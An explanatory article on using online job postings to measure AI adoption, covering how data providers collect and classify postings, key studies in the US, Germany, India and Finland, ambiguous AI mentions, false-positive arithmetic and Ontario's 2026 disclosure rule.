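# Job postings as an indicator of where AI is being deployed

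## How a job posting becomes a measure of AI adoption

A job posting shows that an employer meant to hire someone for particular work in a particular place. Because so much recruitment now happens online, a few companies can gather tens of millions of postings a year and turn them into data. Economists, central banks and security analysts use the data to infer which firms and industries are adopting artificial intelligence (AI).

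The appeal is mostly practical. Few firms have to disclose whether they use AI, and statistical agencies find out by asking them, which takes time. O’Kane, in *Using Online Labor Market Data to Measure AI Impact*, puts the US volume at upwards of 30 million postings a year, enough to follow a single narrow technology, and reckons that surveys often lag by at least a month. (O’Kane wrote as research director of Lightcast, a company that sells such data.)

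*US Labor Market Trends* (2026), from the job site Indeed's research arm, Indeed Hiring Lab, reports that 5.4% of US postings contained AI-related terms at the end of April 2026. Days later, 19.8% of US firms reported using AI, according to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026). The first figure is a share of advertisements rather than firms, and several steps separate a firm's use of AI from a mention of AI in its job postings.

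### From advertisement to database

In a hypothetical example, an insurer in Columbus, Ohio wants a claims analyst who can work with machine learning, the branch of AI in which software learns patterns from data. Its recruiters write an advertisement and post it on the company's careers page on 1 March, then on two job boards a week later.

Lightcast, formerly Burning Glass Technologies, supplies the data behind most of the US research. According to Lightcast's *Job Posting Analytics (JPA) Methodology*, the company draws on more than 220,000 current and past sources and writes a program for each site, called a "spider", that revisits it and copies new postings. Postings from sites it collects from daily appear in the published data within 36 hours.

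The insurer's one vacancy now exists as three advertisements, so Lightcast has to remove the duplicates. Each spider skips anything it has already copied from its own site. Lightcast then compares new advertisements across sites by job title, employer and location, and treats any match within 60 days of the first advertisement as a copy. This removes up to 80% of what it collects. Lightcast says that an employer that ran the same advertisement every day for a year on different sites would add six postings to the count. Two separate openings for claims analysts at the insurer's Columbus office in the same month would probably count as one. Lightcast also discards about 1% of postings a month as bad data. Its examples of spam include some gig-economy, trucking and military advertisements, which matters to anyone using the data to study defence.

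Lightcast then codes each posting by employer, location, occupation and skills. It strips endings such as "Inc." from the employer's name and matches the name to a list that carries industry codes. It generally files a subsidiary under its parent, so a large group can appear as an AI employer because of one small unit. If a posting names several cities, Lightcast records only the first. It assigns the occupation using hand-written rules, or a machine-learning model where no rule fits. Another model identifies skills, 13 per posting on average, and uses the surrounding words to determine whether "AWS" means Amazon Web Services or the American Welding Society.

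Lightcast repeats these steps every month on its entire archive. In January 2025 it added the skill "Generative AI Agents" (generative AI produces text, code or images on request, as ChatGPT does), which it could then find in old postings too. Two researchers who download the figures for the same year at different times may therefore get different numbers.

Other providers collect postings differently. Indeed combines the postings that employers place on its site with others that it gathers from careers pages and recruitment software. It also removes duplicates, but Indeed Hiring Lab cautions that it does this for job seekers, who want to see each job once, and that the procedure was not designed to count available jobs accurately. LinkUp uses only employers' own websites, more than 80,000 of them, and adds new listings and removes dead ones every night. It would include postings from the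 insurer's careers page but miss a small firm that advertises only on job boards. Some countries also have national job banks, such as the National Labor Exchange in the United States, which opens its records to researchers. _Extracting O*NET Features from the NLx Corpus_ uses more than 155 million of its advertisements to build public monthly data for 2015 to 2025. No provider covers jobs that employers never advertise online.

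Every provider also has to choose whether to count new advertisements or open ones. If the insurer takes its advertisement down on 20 April, the posting is "newly posted" only in March but "active" in both March and April. Lightcast closes a posting when the page disappears, or after at most 60 days for a single advertisement and 121 days for a posting that combines several. The choice can change the measured share of AI jobs considerably. For example, if 6% of new postings are for AI jobs and these stay open twice as long as the rest, AI jobs will make up about 11% of open postings on an average day, even though employers' demand is the same in both counts.

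### Flagging a posting as AI-related

The insurer's advertisement for a claims analyst counts as an AI posting only if the method used to classify postings flags it as one, and different methods use different criteria.

The simplest method is to search postings for keywords. The Indeed AI Tracker reports each month the share of postings that contain terms from a set list. Indeed Hiring Lab's examples of these terms include "machine learning", "artificial intelligence" and "large language models", but also "data science", so an advertisement for a conventional statistician can be counted even if it doesn't mention AI.

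Most research instead counts a job as an AI job if it requires any skill on a list, which O’Kane calls the "basket-of-skills" approach. Stanford University's annual AI Index applies this method to Lightcast data. According to Our World in Data's *Share of artificial intelligence jobs among all job postings*, one listed skill is enough, the list changes each year, and it includes skills in AI ethics and governance. The method counts both an engineer who builds a model and a curriculum writer who uses ChatGPT for copyediting. O’Kane considers that breadth an advantage, but CSET, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University, considers it a fault because it combines people who build AI systems with people who use AI tools and workers whose tasks AI might change. Including the curriculum writer makes sense for measuring where firms use AI, but not for measuring specialist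 demand, meaning demand for people who build or maintain AI systems.

CSET trained a classifier, a program that judges the whole text of a posting. *Identifying the AI Development Workforce* (Subbu Rathinam and Kinoshita, 2026) describes the procedure. Experts labelled 1,023 postings by hand, reading the duties as well as the job title, and judged 230 of them to be AI development jobs. The team turned the experts' reasoning into more than 60 rough rules, used these to label 50,000 postings, and trained a statistical model on the result. On a small test set of 108 hand-labelled postings, the model achieved an F1 score of 91.7%. F1 combines the proportion of flagged postings that are AI development jobs with the proportion of AI development jobs that are flagged.

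The classifier found 331,445 AI development postings from 2025 in Lightcast's archive, about 0.8% of the total. It found 1.6 million from January 2010 to February 2026. CSET's older method, which counted every posting in a chosen set of occupations, gives 80 million for the same advertisements. This fiftyfold difference comes from the definition alone, which is a good reason to check how a figure was produced before interpreting it. The classifier probably wouldn't count the claims analyst's posting unless the job involved helping a data science team build something.

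Language models can also sort postings. LinkUp and the University of Maryland fine-tuned one for their map of AI jobs, and the University of Maryland's *Where are the new AI jobs?* reports that it is more than 90% accurate, compared with false positives of up to 70% in earlier keyword studies. No flagging method removes the separate difficulty of knowing what employers mean by the words they use.

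### Three statistics that look alike

After flagging the AI postings, analysts summarise them in one of three ways. Suppose 100 firms post 1,000 jobs in a given period, including 60 AI postings. Four firms posted all 60, and those four posted 150 jobs in total.

| Statistic | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| AI posting share | 60 AI postings ÷ 1,000 postings | 6% |
| AI-posting firms | 4 firms ÷ 100 firms | 4% |
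| AI share within AI-posting firms | 60 AI postings ÷ 150 postings | 40% |

The AI posting share equals the proportion of all postings that come from AI-posting firms (15% here) multiplied by the AI share within those firms (40%). It can therefore rise without any new firm adopting AI, if the four firms hire more or mention AI in a larger share of their postings.

The within-firm figure also depends on whether it pools all the firms' postings or averages each firm's percentage. If one of the four firms posts 120 jobs, 30 of them AI postings, and the other three post ten jobs each, all AI postings, pooling gives 40% and averaging gives 81%.

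Published figures vary with how AI postings are identified and which firms are counted. On Indeed, 4.2% of postings mentioned AI in December 2025. Indeed Hiring Lab found that 5.7% of firms had at least one AI posting in November 2025, up from about 2% in 2018, and that on average more than 40% of those firms' postings mentioned AI. Almost 90% of all AI postings in 2025 came from 1% of firms. *AI Adoption and Firms' Job-Posting Behavior* (Liu and Webber, 2026), a Federal Reserve note based on Lightcast data, reports a similar share of firms with AI postings, 5.5% in 2025, but puts AI postings at only 1.6% of the total across all firms and 8.6% among firms that had ever had one. Part of the gap arises because the note counts only postings that list AI or machine learning as a required skill. The 8.6% average is also lowered by firms that have stopped posting AI jobs, such as one that advertised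 a single AI job in 2023 and none since.

Counting a firm as an adopter if any of its postings mentions AI favours large employers. Indeed Hiring Lab ranked firms by number of postings and found that 49.9% of the top 1% had an AI posting, compared with 1.3% of the bottom third. Large firms may well be ahead in adopting AI, but they also have more postings that could mention it. If every posting had the same 1% chance of mentioning AI, a firm with one posting would count as an adopter 1% of the time and a firm with 100 postings 63% of the time.

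The AI share of postings also depends on how many other jobs employers post. When the Indeed AI Tracker reached its December 2025 high, the number of AI postings was 134% above its February 2020 level but still below its early 2022 peak, according to Indeed Hiring Lab. The share set a record because total postings had fallen since early 2022. They have stayed low, with FRED's *Job Postings on Indeed in the United States* (2026), an index set at 100 in February 2020, at 103.45 on 18 September 2026.

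### From a decision to AI in use

Anyone who treats any of these statistics as a sign of AI adoption, meaning the actual use of AI by a firm or its workers, is assuming a chain of events. A firm decides to use AI, advertises for someone who can implement it, hires that person, and puts a system into operation. Eventually it reports the use, for instance by telling the Census Bureau's Business Trends and Outlook Survey (BTOS) that it used AI in some business function in the past two weeks.

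Any step between a job posting and adoption can fail. The insurer may lose its budget and hire nobody, or hire an analyst whose project never goes live. If the project succeeds, the insurer stops advertising while the system keeps running for years. Because postings record attempts to add staff, they can miss a firm that already uses AI heavily but has no vacancies.

Many firms adopt AI without advertising any AI jobs, most easily by buying software. An insurer whose claims software gains AI features in an update has adopted AI without posting a job. Indeed Hiring Lab accepts that AI use may become widespread this way while hiring hardly reflects it. In *Artificial Intelligence, Productivity, and the Workforce*, Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues (2026) surveyed nearly 750 corporate executives and found that more than half of the firms had already invested in AI. That is far above any estimate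 of the share of firms posting AI jobs, though the samples differ.

A firm can also retrain its existing workers. Liberty Street Economics reports that in the New York Fed's regional surveys of August 2026, just over a third of the service firms that used AI had retrained workers, while about 13% had hired more workers because of it. No manufacturer had hired more workers because of AI. If those proportions hold elsewhere, extra hiring will never identify most firms that use AI. Contractors also make AI use harder to locate. When a hospital pays a consultancy to install an AI system, any advertisement for the engineers carries the consultancy's name and industry code, so the data record the AI demand under consulting.

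Workers may start using AI without waiting for their employer to introduce it. In *Low Barriers, High Stakes*, Arntz, Baum and colleagues (2026) surveyed nearly 10,000 employees in Germany in 2024 and found that 64% used AI tools at work, though only 20% did so frequently. Only about a third of users said that their employer had introduced their main tool. The pattern seems similar in American firms. In Census data for November 2025 to January 2026, *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026) found that 18% of firms used AI in a business function, while workers used it for their tasks in 23%. So in at least 5% of firms, workers were using AI even though the firm reported no use in any business function.

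Calling job postings a leading indicator of AI adoption assumes that they change before adoption does, and that they improve forecasts of adoption beyond what past adoption figures allow. The order is at least plausible for specialist hiring, since a firm that plans to build an AI system needs engineers first. But an employer advertising for a marketing assistant who knows ChatGPT may have had the whole department using it for a year, in which case the posting follows adoption.

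## Studies that infer adoption from the hiring of AI specialists

In the late 2010s there were few records of which firms used AI, so economists studying its effects used hiring as a substitute. A bank that wanted software to detect fraud had to find people who could build it, and its job advertisements usually named the techniques they would need. Researchers had already measured technology through the people who run it. *AI and Services-Led Growth* (Copestake, Marczinek and colleagues, 2023) cites earlier work that counted engineers on LinkedIn or "technology workers" in French firms.

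*Artificial Intelligence and Jobs* (Acemoglu, Autor and colleagues, 2022) set the pattern that later studies of AI postings followed or reacted against. It says that adoption leaves "footprints" when an employer hires AI specialists, and it looks for those footprints in almost all US online postings.

### The US design

The data came from Lightcast and covered 2007 and January 2010 to October 2018. Acemoglu and colleagues grouped the postings into "establishments", each consisting of all of one firm's postings in one local labour market. An insurer hiring in both Columbus and Cleveland would count as two establishments.

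A posting counted as an AI posting if it asked for any of 33 skills, from "machine learning" and "speech recognition" to named software tools such as Keras. The list did not include the phrase "artificial intelligence". A broader list of everything Lightcast classified under AI, machine learning, language processing and data science gave similar results, but the authors preferred the narrow list because the broad one might pick up ordinary IT work.

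To treat these postings as a measure of adoption, the study needed an assumption about how firms use AI. In its model, an establishment combines AI software and equipment bought from outside with specialists on its own payroll, in fixed proportions:

AI services = min(AI capital, in-house AI workers)

An establishment with ten units of software but only four of specialists gets four units of AI. Under this rule, more AI always requires more specialists. Acemoglu and colleagues acknowledged in a footnote that firms might use outside contractors instead, in which case postings would understate the firms' use of AI.

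Simply comparing establishments that hired AI specialists with those that didn't would have been misleading, because a thriving business hires more of everyone. The study therefore calculated each establishment's AI exposure from the jobs it had advertised in 2010–12, before AI hiring took off:

exposure = sum over occupations of (share of the establishment's postings × AI score of the occupation)

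Suppose 70% of the Columbus insurer's early postings were for claims clerks, with an AI score of 0.8, and 30% were for maintenance staff, with a score of 0.2. Its exposure would be 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.62.

The scores came from three existing indices. Felten, Raj and Seamans asked online workers how relevant progress in nine areas of AI, such as image recognition, was to 52 human abilities, and weighted the answers by how much each occupation relies on those abilities. Webb looked for overlaps between AI patents and job descriptions. Brynjolfsson, Mitchell and Rock scored tasks, including some that existing systems could not yet do, against a 23-item checklist of what makes work suitable for machine learning. The three indices rate many occupations differently. Sales jobs, for example, score high on the checklist and low on Webb's index.

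Acemoglu and colleagues also excluded the information sector and the professional and business services sector, because the study was about firms that use AI and these sectors include the software companies and consultancies that supply it. They were two of the four sectors in which AI postings had risen most sharply, along with finance and manufacturing.

That left about a million establishments. For each one, the study measured how postings changed between 2010–12 and 2016–18 and related the change to exposure. Some versions compared establishments only within the same industry, and others only within the same firm.

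### What the US postings showed

AI postings grew from 2010 and rose sharply around 2015–16, mostly at establishments whose tasks were more exposed to AI. An increase of one standard deviation in exposure on the index from Felten and colleagues, roughly the difference between finance and mining, was associated with about 16% more growth in AI postings. The figure was 9% among establishments in the same industry and 17% among those in the same firm. However, exposure explained less than 3% of the variation in AI hiring.

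Exposed establishments also dropped more previously listed skills from their non-AI postings, and added more new ones, than less exposed establishments did. This is what one would expect if software was taking over some tasks and creating others.

The theory left open whether those establishments would hire more people or fewer. For a small change, the model gives:

% change in non-AI jobs = [−1 + (ερ − 1)π] × exposure

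Here exposure is the share of work that AI can now do. The −1 represents displacement, the loss of that work to software. The second term represents the extra business from lower costs. In it, π is the cost saving on the automated tasks, ρ is how far prices fall with costs, and ε is how strongly customers respond to lower prices. If AI saves 30% on those tasks, prices fall fully in line with costs and ε is 3, the bracket equals −1 + (2 × 0.3) = −0.4. An establishment with 10% of its work exposed would then cut other jobs by 4%. It would add such jobs only if the second term exceeded 1.

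Displacement seemed to be the stronger effect in the data. One standard deviation more exposure was associated with about 14% fewer non-AI postings, or about 5% fewer when comparing establishments of the same firm. The timing was also consistent with displacement, with no clear relationship in 2010–14 and a 12% fall in 2014–18, when AI hiring surged. Webb's index gave similar but less stable results, and the third index showed no consistent fall.

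None of this was visible across whole industries or occupations, where employment and wages moved much the same whether exposure to AI was high or low. Acemoglu and colleagues concluded that AI use was still too limited to affect employment and wages at that level. But their industry data ended in 2016, so the industry comparison missed most of the surge.

### Why the result is not proof of cause

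The study compared workplaces that already differed in 2010, rather than assigning AI at random. An office full of clerks and analysts differs from a mine in many ways, and anything else that affected office work over the following eight years, such as offshoring, could look like an effect of AI. Acemoglu and colleagues tested some other explanations and found that controlling for exposure to conventional software, or for the number of sales and administrative jobs, barely changed the main estimates, though such controls can't account for differences that nobody measured.

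There are two further reasons for caution about the negative result. First, on Webb's index, without controls, exposed establishments were already cutting non-AI postings in 2010–14, before most of the growth in AI hiring. Second, the plain correlation between AI hiring and other hiring was positive. The negative result comes only from the small part of AI hiring that exposure predicts. It may still hold for that part, where AI replaces existing tasks, but it is weak evidence about the typical firm that hired AI specialists.

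### Scoring every skill by its neighbours

*Artificial intelligence, firm growth, and product innovation* (Babina, Fedyk and colleagues, 2024) found that firms that hired AI specialists grew faster than others. The study also gave researchers a new way to identify AI jobs.

A fixed list of skills can include the wrong terms and miss new ones. The 33 skills used by Acemoglu and colleagues include Keras, for example, but not TensorFlow, Google's widely used machine-learning software. Babina and colleagues instead let the postings decide. They started from four core terms (artificial intelligence, machine learning, natural language processing and computer vision) and scored about 15,000 skills by how often each appeared alongside them:

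score of skill *s* = postings that require *s* and also contain a core AI term ÷ all postings that require *s*

A skill's score is the share of postings requiring it that also mention a core term, either among the required skills or in the job title. TensorFlow scored 0.9, data modeling 0.04, and Microsoft Office 0.003.

Babina and colleagues scored each posting by averaging the scores of all the skills it required, and counted it as an AI posting if the average was above 0.1. They chose that cut-off after inspecting postings by hand, and found that 0.05 or 0.15 gave similar results. The hypothetical postings below use their skill scores.

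| Skills required | Average score | AI posting? |
|---|---|---|
| TensorFlow, data modeling, Microsoft Office | (0.9 + 0.04 + 0.003) ÷ 3 = 0.31 | Yes |
| Data modeling, Microsoft Office | (0.04 + 0.003) ÷ 2 = 0.02 | No |
| TensorFlow and nine skills that each score 0.003 | (0.9 + 0.027) ÷ 10 = 0.09 | No |

The second posting shows that the method can separate AI work from ordinary data analysis. The third shows that it can miss a real AI requirement when the employer also lists many routine skills. Counting every posting that lists even one AI skill has the opposite problem, because it can include jobs that involve little AI work.

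### What résumés add

To find out whom firms actually employed, Babina and colleagues used about 535 million career profiles from Cognism, a company that compiles them for sales and recruitment. The profiles covered about 64% of the US workforce in 2018. The researchers searched people's job titles, job descriptions, patents, publications and awards for the 67 skills most closely tied to AI in the postings.

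Résumés correct two of the errors that come from relying on job postings. A firm that advertises for AI specialists and can't find any looks like an adopter in the postings but not in the résumés. A firm that buys an AI start-up gains a team without posting any jobs, but the team members' résumés list their new employer.

Both sources showed similar growth. At listed US companies, AI postings rose from 0.1% of postings in 2010 to 0.8% in 2018, and AI workers rose from 0.04% of employees in 2007 to 0.29% in 2018. The median firm, however, showed no increase on either measure from 2010 to 2018. Babina and colleagues describe the two measures as highly correlated, but this overstates how closely they agree on individual firms. When firms were ranked by AI share on each measure, the correlation between the rankings was 0.27 in 2010 and 0.48 in 2018. Postings were therefore a much better guide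 to the overall trend than to how firms ranked.

The main analysis excluded technology firms and compared firms' AI hiring and growth between 2010 and 2018. Firms whose share of AI workers rose by one standard deviation more than others' had about 20% more growth in sales, 18% more in employment and 22% more in market value. Sales began to respond two to three years after the hiring. The gains went to larger firms, and the smallest third had none once the study controlled for other differences between firms.

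Fast-growing firms might simply have had more money to spend on AI. To address this, Babina and colleagues used firms' past recruiting. Firms that already employed many science and engineering graduates from universities strong in AI research before 2010 could find AI talent more easily once demand rose. Growth in AI hiring that came from these ties was associated with faster growth in sales and employment. This is better evidence of cause than a plain comparison of firms, but it assumes that the ties helped firms only through AI. Babina and colleagues controlled for ties to top-ranked universities and to those strong in computer science generally, since their graduates could help a firm in other ways.

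Firms that hired more AI specialists seemed to grow through new products. They registered more trademarks and product patents, while their sales per worker didn't change.

Acemoglu and colleagues found less hiring at workplaces whose tasks AI could do, while Babina and colleagues found more hiring at large listed companies that built AI teams. These findings do not contradict each other, because the studies compared different things. The positive correlation in Acemoglu and colleagues' own data also agrees with Babina and colleagues' result. An increase in AI postings could therefore accompany expansion in one firm and fewer jobs in another, and postings alone are not enough to tell which is happening.

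### Germany, India and Finland

Other researchers applied the same idea to job postings in Germany (Gonschor and Storm, 2023, *The Diffusion of Artificial Intelligence*), India (Copestake and colleagues), and Finland (Bäck, Hajikhani and colleagues, 2022, *Return of the Solow-paradox in AI?*).

| Country and study | Postings | Measure | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Germany, Gonschor and Storm | 22 million | Firms seeking AI skills | 3% in 2017 to 4.8% in 2021 |
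| Germany, Gonschor and Storm | 22 million | AI posting share | 1.1% in 2017 to 1.7% in 2021 |
| India, Copestake and colleagues | 15.5 million, services only | AI posting share | 0.37% in 2015 to 1.03% in 2019 |
| Finland, Bäck and colleagues | 407,000 | Firms in a matched sample seeking AI skills | 2.3% in 2013 to 13% in 2019 |

The figures all rise, but their levels are not comparable. Finland's 13%, far above Germany's 4.8%, comes from a small and unusual sample. Bäck and colleagues began with 3,094 firms that had posted at least one AI-related job, under a very broad definition that included supporting technologies such as cloud computing and databases. They could match 821 of these firms to company accounts, and 721 remained in the final analysis. The 13% is the share of that group, not of Finnish firms in general, that used the most specific terms, such as "machine learning", in 2019.

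The language of the search terms also affected the results. Gonschor and Storm had the full text of each posting, so they could write their own list of terms in German and English. They searched only the skills requirements in each posting, to avoid counting employers that merely boasted about AI, and checked 500 flagged postings by hand. When they used an existing list without German translations, the share of firms seeking AI skills fell to between 1% and 3%. When they added general programming languages and supporting technologies, it rose to about 13%. In a 2021 survey by the research institute ZEW, 10% of German firms reported using AI, about twice Gonschor and Storm's preferred figure.

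In Germany and India, AI postings were concentrated among big employers. The share of large German firms seeking AI skills rose from 4% to 7%, while the share of smaller ones stayed near 3%. In India, the 14 largest job advertisers placed 10% of all postings but 31% of AI postings. Bangalore had more than 30% of the country's AI vacancies.

The Indian study came closest to repeating the American one. It used data from the country's largest jobs website, Webb's exposure index and nearly the same list of AI skills, and it also left out the sectors that supply AI. It found that at establishments whose AI postings grew 1% faster, other postings grew about 3.6 percentage points more slowly. The equivalent US figure, using comparisons within firms, was about 0.3.

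The gap is due more to the method than to India. The Indian estimate divides the effect of exposure on other hiring by its effect on AI hiring, which was tiny. One standard deviation more exposure raised AI postings by only 1.9%, compared with 9% to 17% in the United States. Multiplying 3.6 by 1.9% gives about 7% fewer other postings for each standard deviation of exposure, which is within the US range of 5% to 14%. The 3.6 figure would be too large if exposed establishments cut hiring for any reason that didn't involve recruiting AI specialists, including AI they had bought.

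As in the United States, the effects were weaker at larger scales. Copestake and colleagues found no significant change in employment across Indian districts, and Gonschor and Storm found none across German local industries. The German study did find that a rise of ten percentage points in the AI posting share was associated with wages about 1% higher. Germany's share rose by only 0.6 points from 2017 to 2021, so at that rate the effect on average pay would have been about 0.06%.

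Bäck and colleagues asked whether AI had made firms more productive. The "Solow paradox" in their title refers to economist Robert Solow's observation that computers were visible everywhere except in the productivity statistics. Finnish firms that had advertised an AI job three years earlier had about €43,000 more revenue per employee than otherwise expected. The number of AI jobs they advertised made no detectable difference. The gain appeared only in firms with at least 500 employees, and even there the earliest adopters did worse at first. Revenue per employee is a rough measure, because a firm can raise it by outsourcing work. Still, the delay is similar to the two to three years that Babina and colleagues found, and both results suggest that firms hired for AI projects well before those projects paid off.

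### Did AI spread like a general purpose technology?

Economists call inventions such as the steam engine and electricity "general purpose technologies". Copestake and colleagues say such a technology must be widely used across sectors, have room to improve, and lead to further inventions in the industries that use it. In 2023, Goldfarb, Taska and Teodoridis used job postings to examine whether AI is a general purpose technology, and Copestake and colleagues cite their work as part of growing evidence that it is.

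Postings are best suited to the first test because they show which industries want a skill, but the results were mixed. Babina and colleagues found that AI hiring rose in almost every US sector between 2007–14 and 2015–18, though the information sector stayed well ahead, as its share of AI postings rose from 0.57% to 1.68%. In Germany the share stayed between 0.5% and 1% in most industries, and business services and capital goods accounted for much of the growth. In India the share in finance grew tenfold between 2016 and 2018, while call centres' demand for speech recognition skills boomed early and then fell.

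Copestake and colleagues also examined whether AI hiring spread between neighbouring firms. After the first firm in an Indian city and industry advertised an AI job, the share of AI jobs in the postings of other local firms in that industry rose by more than 0.2 percentage points within a year. That was substantial compared with the national average of 1%, but the effect was by far the strongest in IT and software. So by the end of the 2010s, AI hiring had reached most industries but was still uncommon in many of them. However, most firms that use electricity employ no electrical engineers, and AI can likewise come into general use without every industry hiring specialists in it.

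### Why ready-made AI weakened the measure

Demand for AI specialists reflects AI that a firm develops or adapts itself. In the 2010s it was a reasonable guide to adoption, because much useful AI had to be built around a firm's own data. Copestake and colleagues cite a 2019 McKinsey survey of about 2,000 companies, most of which had developed their AI capabilities in-house and relied mainly on outside hiring for talent. They still expected postings to give a lower bound on adoption. Babina and colleagues also searched résumés for about a hundred bought-in AI products, such as IBM Watson and Salesforce Einstein. Including these products changed the results little, and they argued that even bought software needed AI-skilled staff to run it.

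ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, after the years that all these studies analysed. A claims analyst can use it by typing a request in ordinary English, so the insurer needs no one who knows TensorFlow. The fixed proportions in the model of Acemoglu and colleagues then no longer hold, because the insurer gets AI services without any in-house AI workers. The specialists work for the company that built ChatGPT, which is likely to belong to the information sector that the study deliberately left out. The study's design could once track AI from suppliers to users, but it can now miss almost all the users.

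The measure also becomes unreliable for ranking firms. Suppose one insurer employs 20 machine-learning engineers to build a fraud detector, while a rival gives 5,000 employees a chatbot subscription. The first would rank far ahead on specialist postings, although the second may use much more AI. Employers may still mention such tools in postings for other jobs, but those are a different kind of evidence from postings for engineers.

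*AI and Productivity*, by Acharya, Shao and Xu, dates adoption by when firms installed AI products rather than by their hiring. It finds that adopters went on to file more patents than non-adopters. This measure can pick up a firm that buys AI without hiring anyone to build it. Specialist postings remain useful for the narrower question of which firms are trying to develop AI, and CSET's classifier of AI development jobs uses them for that purpose.

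## What employers mean when a posting mentions AI

The Indeed AI Tracker counts any posting that contains one of its AI-related terms. It can therefore include an insurer's posting for a claims analyst who knows ChatGPT, which counts of specialist postings miss. It also includes a restaurant's posting for a cook if the posting mentions that an AI system will text applicants about interviews. Both add equally to the AI posting share, although the cook will probably never use AI at work.

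### The words around the keyword

Cory Stahle, an economist at Indeed Hiring Lab, examined how common each kind of mention is by searching several hundred thousand US postings for 591 keywords, from "deep learning" to "vibe coding". The postings appeared on Indeed between July 2024 and June 2025. Nearly 74% of the AI postings used the plain term "AI" and only 2% named ChatGPT, so the keyword alone was seldom enough to tell what the employer wanted.

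Stahle therefore extracted the words around each keyword and ran them through a topic model, a program that groups texts with similar vocabulary. This produced 27 themes, which Stahle merged into five categories. Each posting went into the category it matched best, though about a quarter had no clear match.

| Context of the mention | Typical content | Share of AI postings |
|---|---|---|
| Core AI development and use | Building models, adding AI to products, writing prompts | 52.1% |
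| No clear theme | "We are an AI-first company" | About 25% |
| AI recruiting tools | Software that screens or texts applicants | 13.6% |
| Systems design; AI-powered services and tools | Data storage and networks; customer chatbots | About 8% (the remainder) |
| Transport load matching | Software that offers loads to truck drivers | 1% |

The largest category combines people who build AI with people who use it, so the 52% doesn't measure specialist demand. The true share of postings for AI work could even be lower than 52%, because the topic model sorted the words near the keyword, not the duties of the job. If a software company ends every advertisement with a sentence about the models it develops, its advertisement for a receptionist could land in the core category. The category also misses some AI work, since some postings with no clear theme ask for "familiarity with AI" or call for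 its use without explaining what for. But even if every vague mention were about AI work, roughly one in seven AI postings would still concern only recruitment or truck loads.

### Comparing sectors

The mix varies widely by occupation. In food preparation and service, 95% of AI mentions concerned employers' recruiting tools. The figure was about 70% in nursing and medical technician postings, but this is probably too high because some mentions of patient care and healthcare innovation were counted as recruiting when Stahle merged the themes. Load matching appeared in 47% of the driving postings that mentioned AI. In marketing, management, and arts and entertainment, more than 60% of AI postings fell into the core category.

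These differences can make comparisons between sectors badly misleading. Suppose 2% of food preparation postings and 5% of marketing postings mention AI, which makes AI work seem two and a half times as common in marketing. If 95% of the food preparation mentions are about recruitment, at most 0.1% of food preparation postings involve AI in the job itself. If 60% of the marketing mentions are about core AI, the marketing figure is 3%, which is at least 30 times as high.

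Whether it is an error to count postings that mention AI only because the employer recruits with it depends on what the postings are used to measure. A restaurant chain that screens applicants with AI has adopted AI and ought to count as a user in the Census Bureau's BTOS. The mention is misleading only as evidence that cooks work with AI or that the chain wants staff with AI skills.

### Promotional mentions

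Some employers mention AI to impress applicants or investors. Stahle quotes one that invited job seekers to join "the next great AI growth story". CSET gives such signalling as one reason to treat postings with caution. It also notes that some text is copied from human resources templates and that some requirements are more aspirational than part of the daily work. It warns that a sudden jump in mentions of a fashionable skill may reflect short-lived enthusiasm.

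There is little evidence on how often this happens. The nearest figure is Stahle's 25% with no clear theme. It is a poor estimate because that group includes real but vague requirements, and the core category could include company slogans. Analysts can search only the skills requirements, as Gonschor and Storm did, and those who have the full text can also compare a firm's postings with each other. If the same sentence about AI appears word for word in advertisements for an accountant, a cleaner and an engineer, it describes the company rather than the job.

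Promotional mentions of AI distort trends the most. If mentioning AI goes out of fashion, the share of postings that mention it could fall while the use of AI keeps growing.

### The arithmetic of false positives

Few postings involve AI work, so even a filter that seldom makes mistakes can be wrong about a large proportion of the postings it flags. Suppose that 4% of postings truly involve AI, and that a filter catches 80% of these and wrongly flags 2% of the others. Out of 10,000 postings, 400 involve AI and the filter catches 320. It also flags 192 of the remaining 9,600. The total is 512, so the reported share is 5.1%, and 37.5% of the flags are wrong. The reported share looks fairly close to the true one only because the 80 postings the filter missed offset some of the 192 wrong flags.

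The general formula is:

reported share = catch rate × true share + false-flag rate × (1 − true share)

The same filter performs very differently in sectors with more or less AI work:

| True share | Reported share | Proportion of flags that are wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 17.6% | 9% |
| 4% | 5.1% | 37.5% |
| 0.5% | 2.4% | 83% |
| 0% | 2.0% | 100% |

A sector with 4% AI work has eight times as much as a sector with 0.5%, but seems to have only about twice as much. A sector with no AI work still shows 2%, which could easily be mistaken for early adoption.

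Anyone who knows both error rates can work backwards:

true share = (reported share − false-flag rate) ÷ (catch rate − false-flag rate)

Here that gives (5.12 − 2) ÷ (80 − 2), or 4%. In practice the rates are hard to measure. Reading a few hundred flagged postings shows how many flags are wrong, but finding the AI postings that were missed means reading unflagged ones. In the example, only 80 of the 9,488 unflagged postings involve AI, so a reader would have to read about 1,200 to find ten.

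The correction also fails if the error rates differ between sectors, as Stahle's results suggest they do, or change over time. If the false-flag rate in the example rose from 2% to 3%, the reported share would rise by about one percentage point even with no change in AI work. In 2026 a change in the law had a similar but much larger effect in Canada.

### Ontario's disclosure rule

On 1 January 2026, Ontario began requiring employers to state in public job postings whether they use AI to screen, assess or select applicants. The Government of Ontario's *Requirements related to publicly advertised job postings* explains that employers need only state that they use AI for this, without describing the system. The rule exempts the provincial government, its agencies, and employers with fewer than 25 employees. It defines AI to include simple systems as well as complex ones, so a cautious employer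 might disclose even basic software for sorting applications.

Aubrey Woessner and Brendon Bernard of Indeed Hiring Lab tracked the effect of Ontario's January 2026 rule in *Ontario Job Postings Highlight the Widespread Use of AI in Hiring Processes* (2026). The share of Ontario postings that mention AI rose from 9% in October 2025 to 28% in May 2026. The increase sped up before January, as employers prepared for the rule. In the rest of Canada, the share rose from 4% to 12%. The average across nine other advanced economies, including the United States, was 7% in May and rising only gradually. In mid-2025, Spain had the highest national share, at 9%.

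This comes close to a natural experiment, because the rule applied in one province and other economies show roughly what would have happened without it. Over those months, the share rose by no more than 4 percentage points in any other country that Hiring Lab tracks, so at least 15 of Ontario's 19 points are hard to explain without the rule. The rest of Canada is a poor comparison because the rule also caused much of its eight-point rise. Large retailers added the disclosure to their postings in other provinces, where no law required it. Subtracting that rise would therefore understate the rule's effect, putting it at only 11 points.

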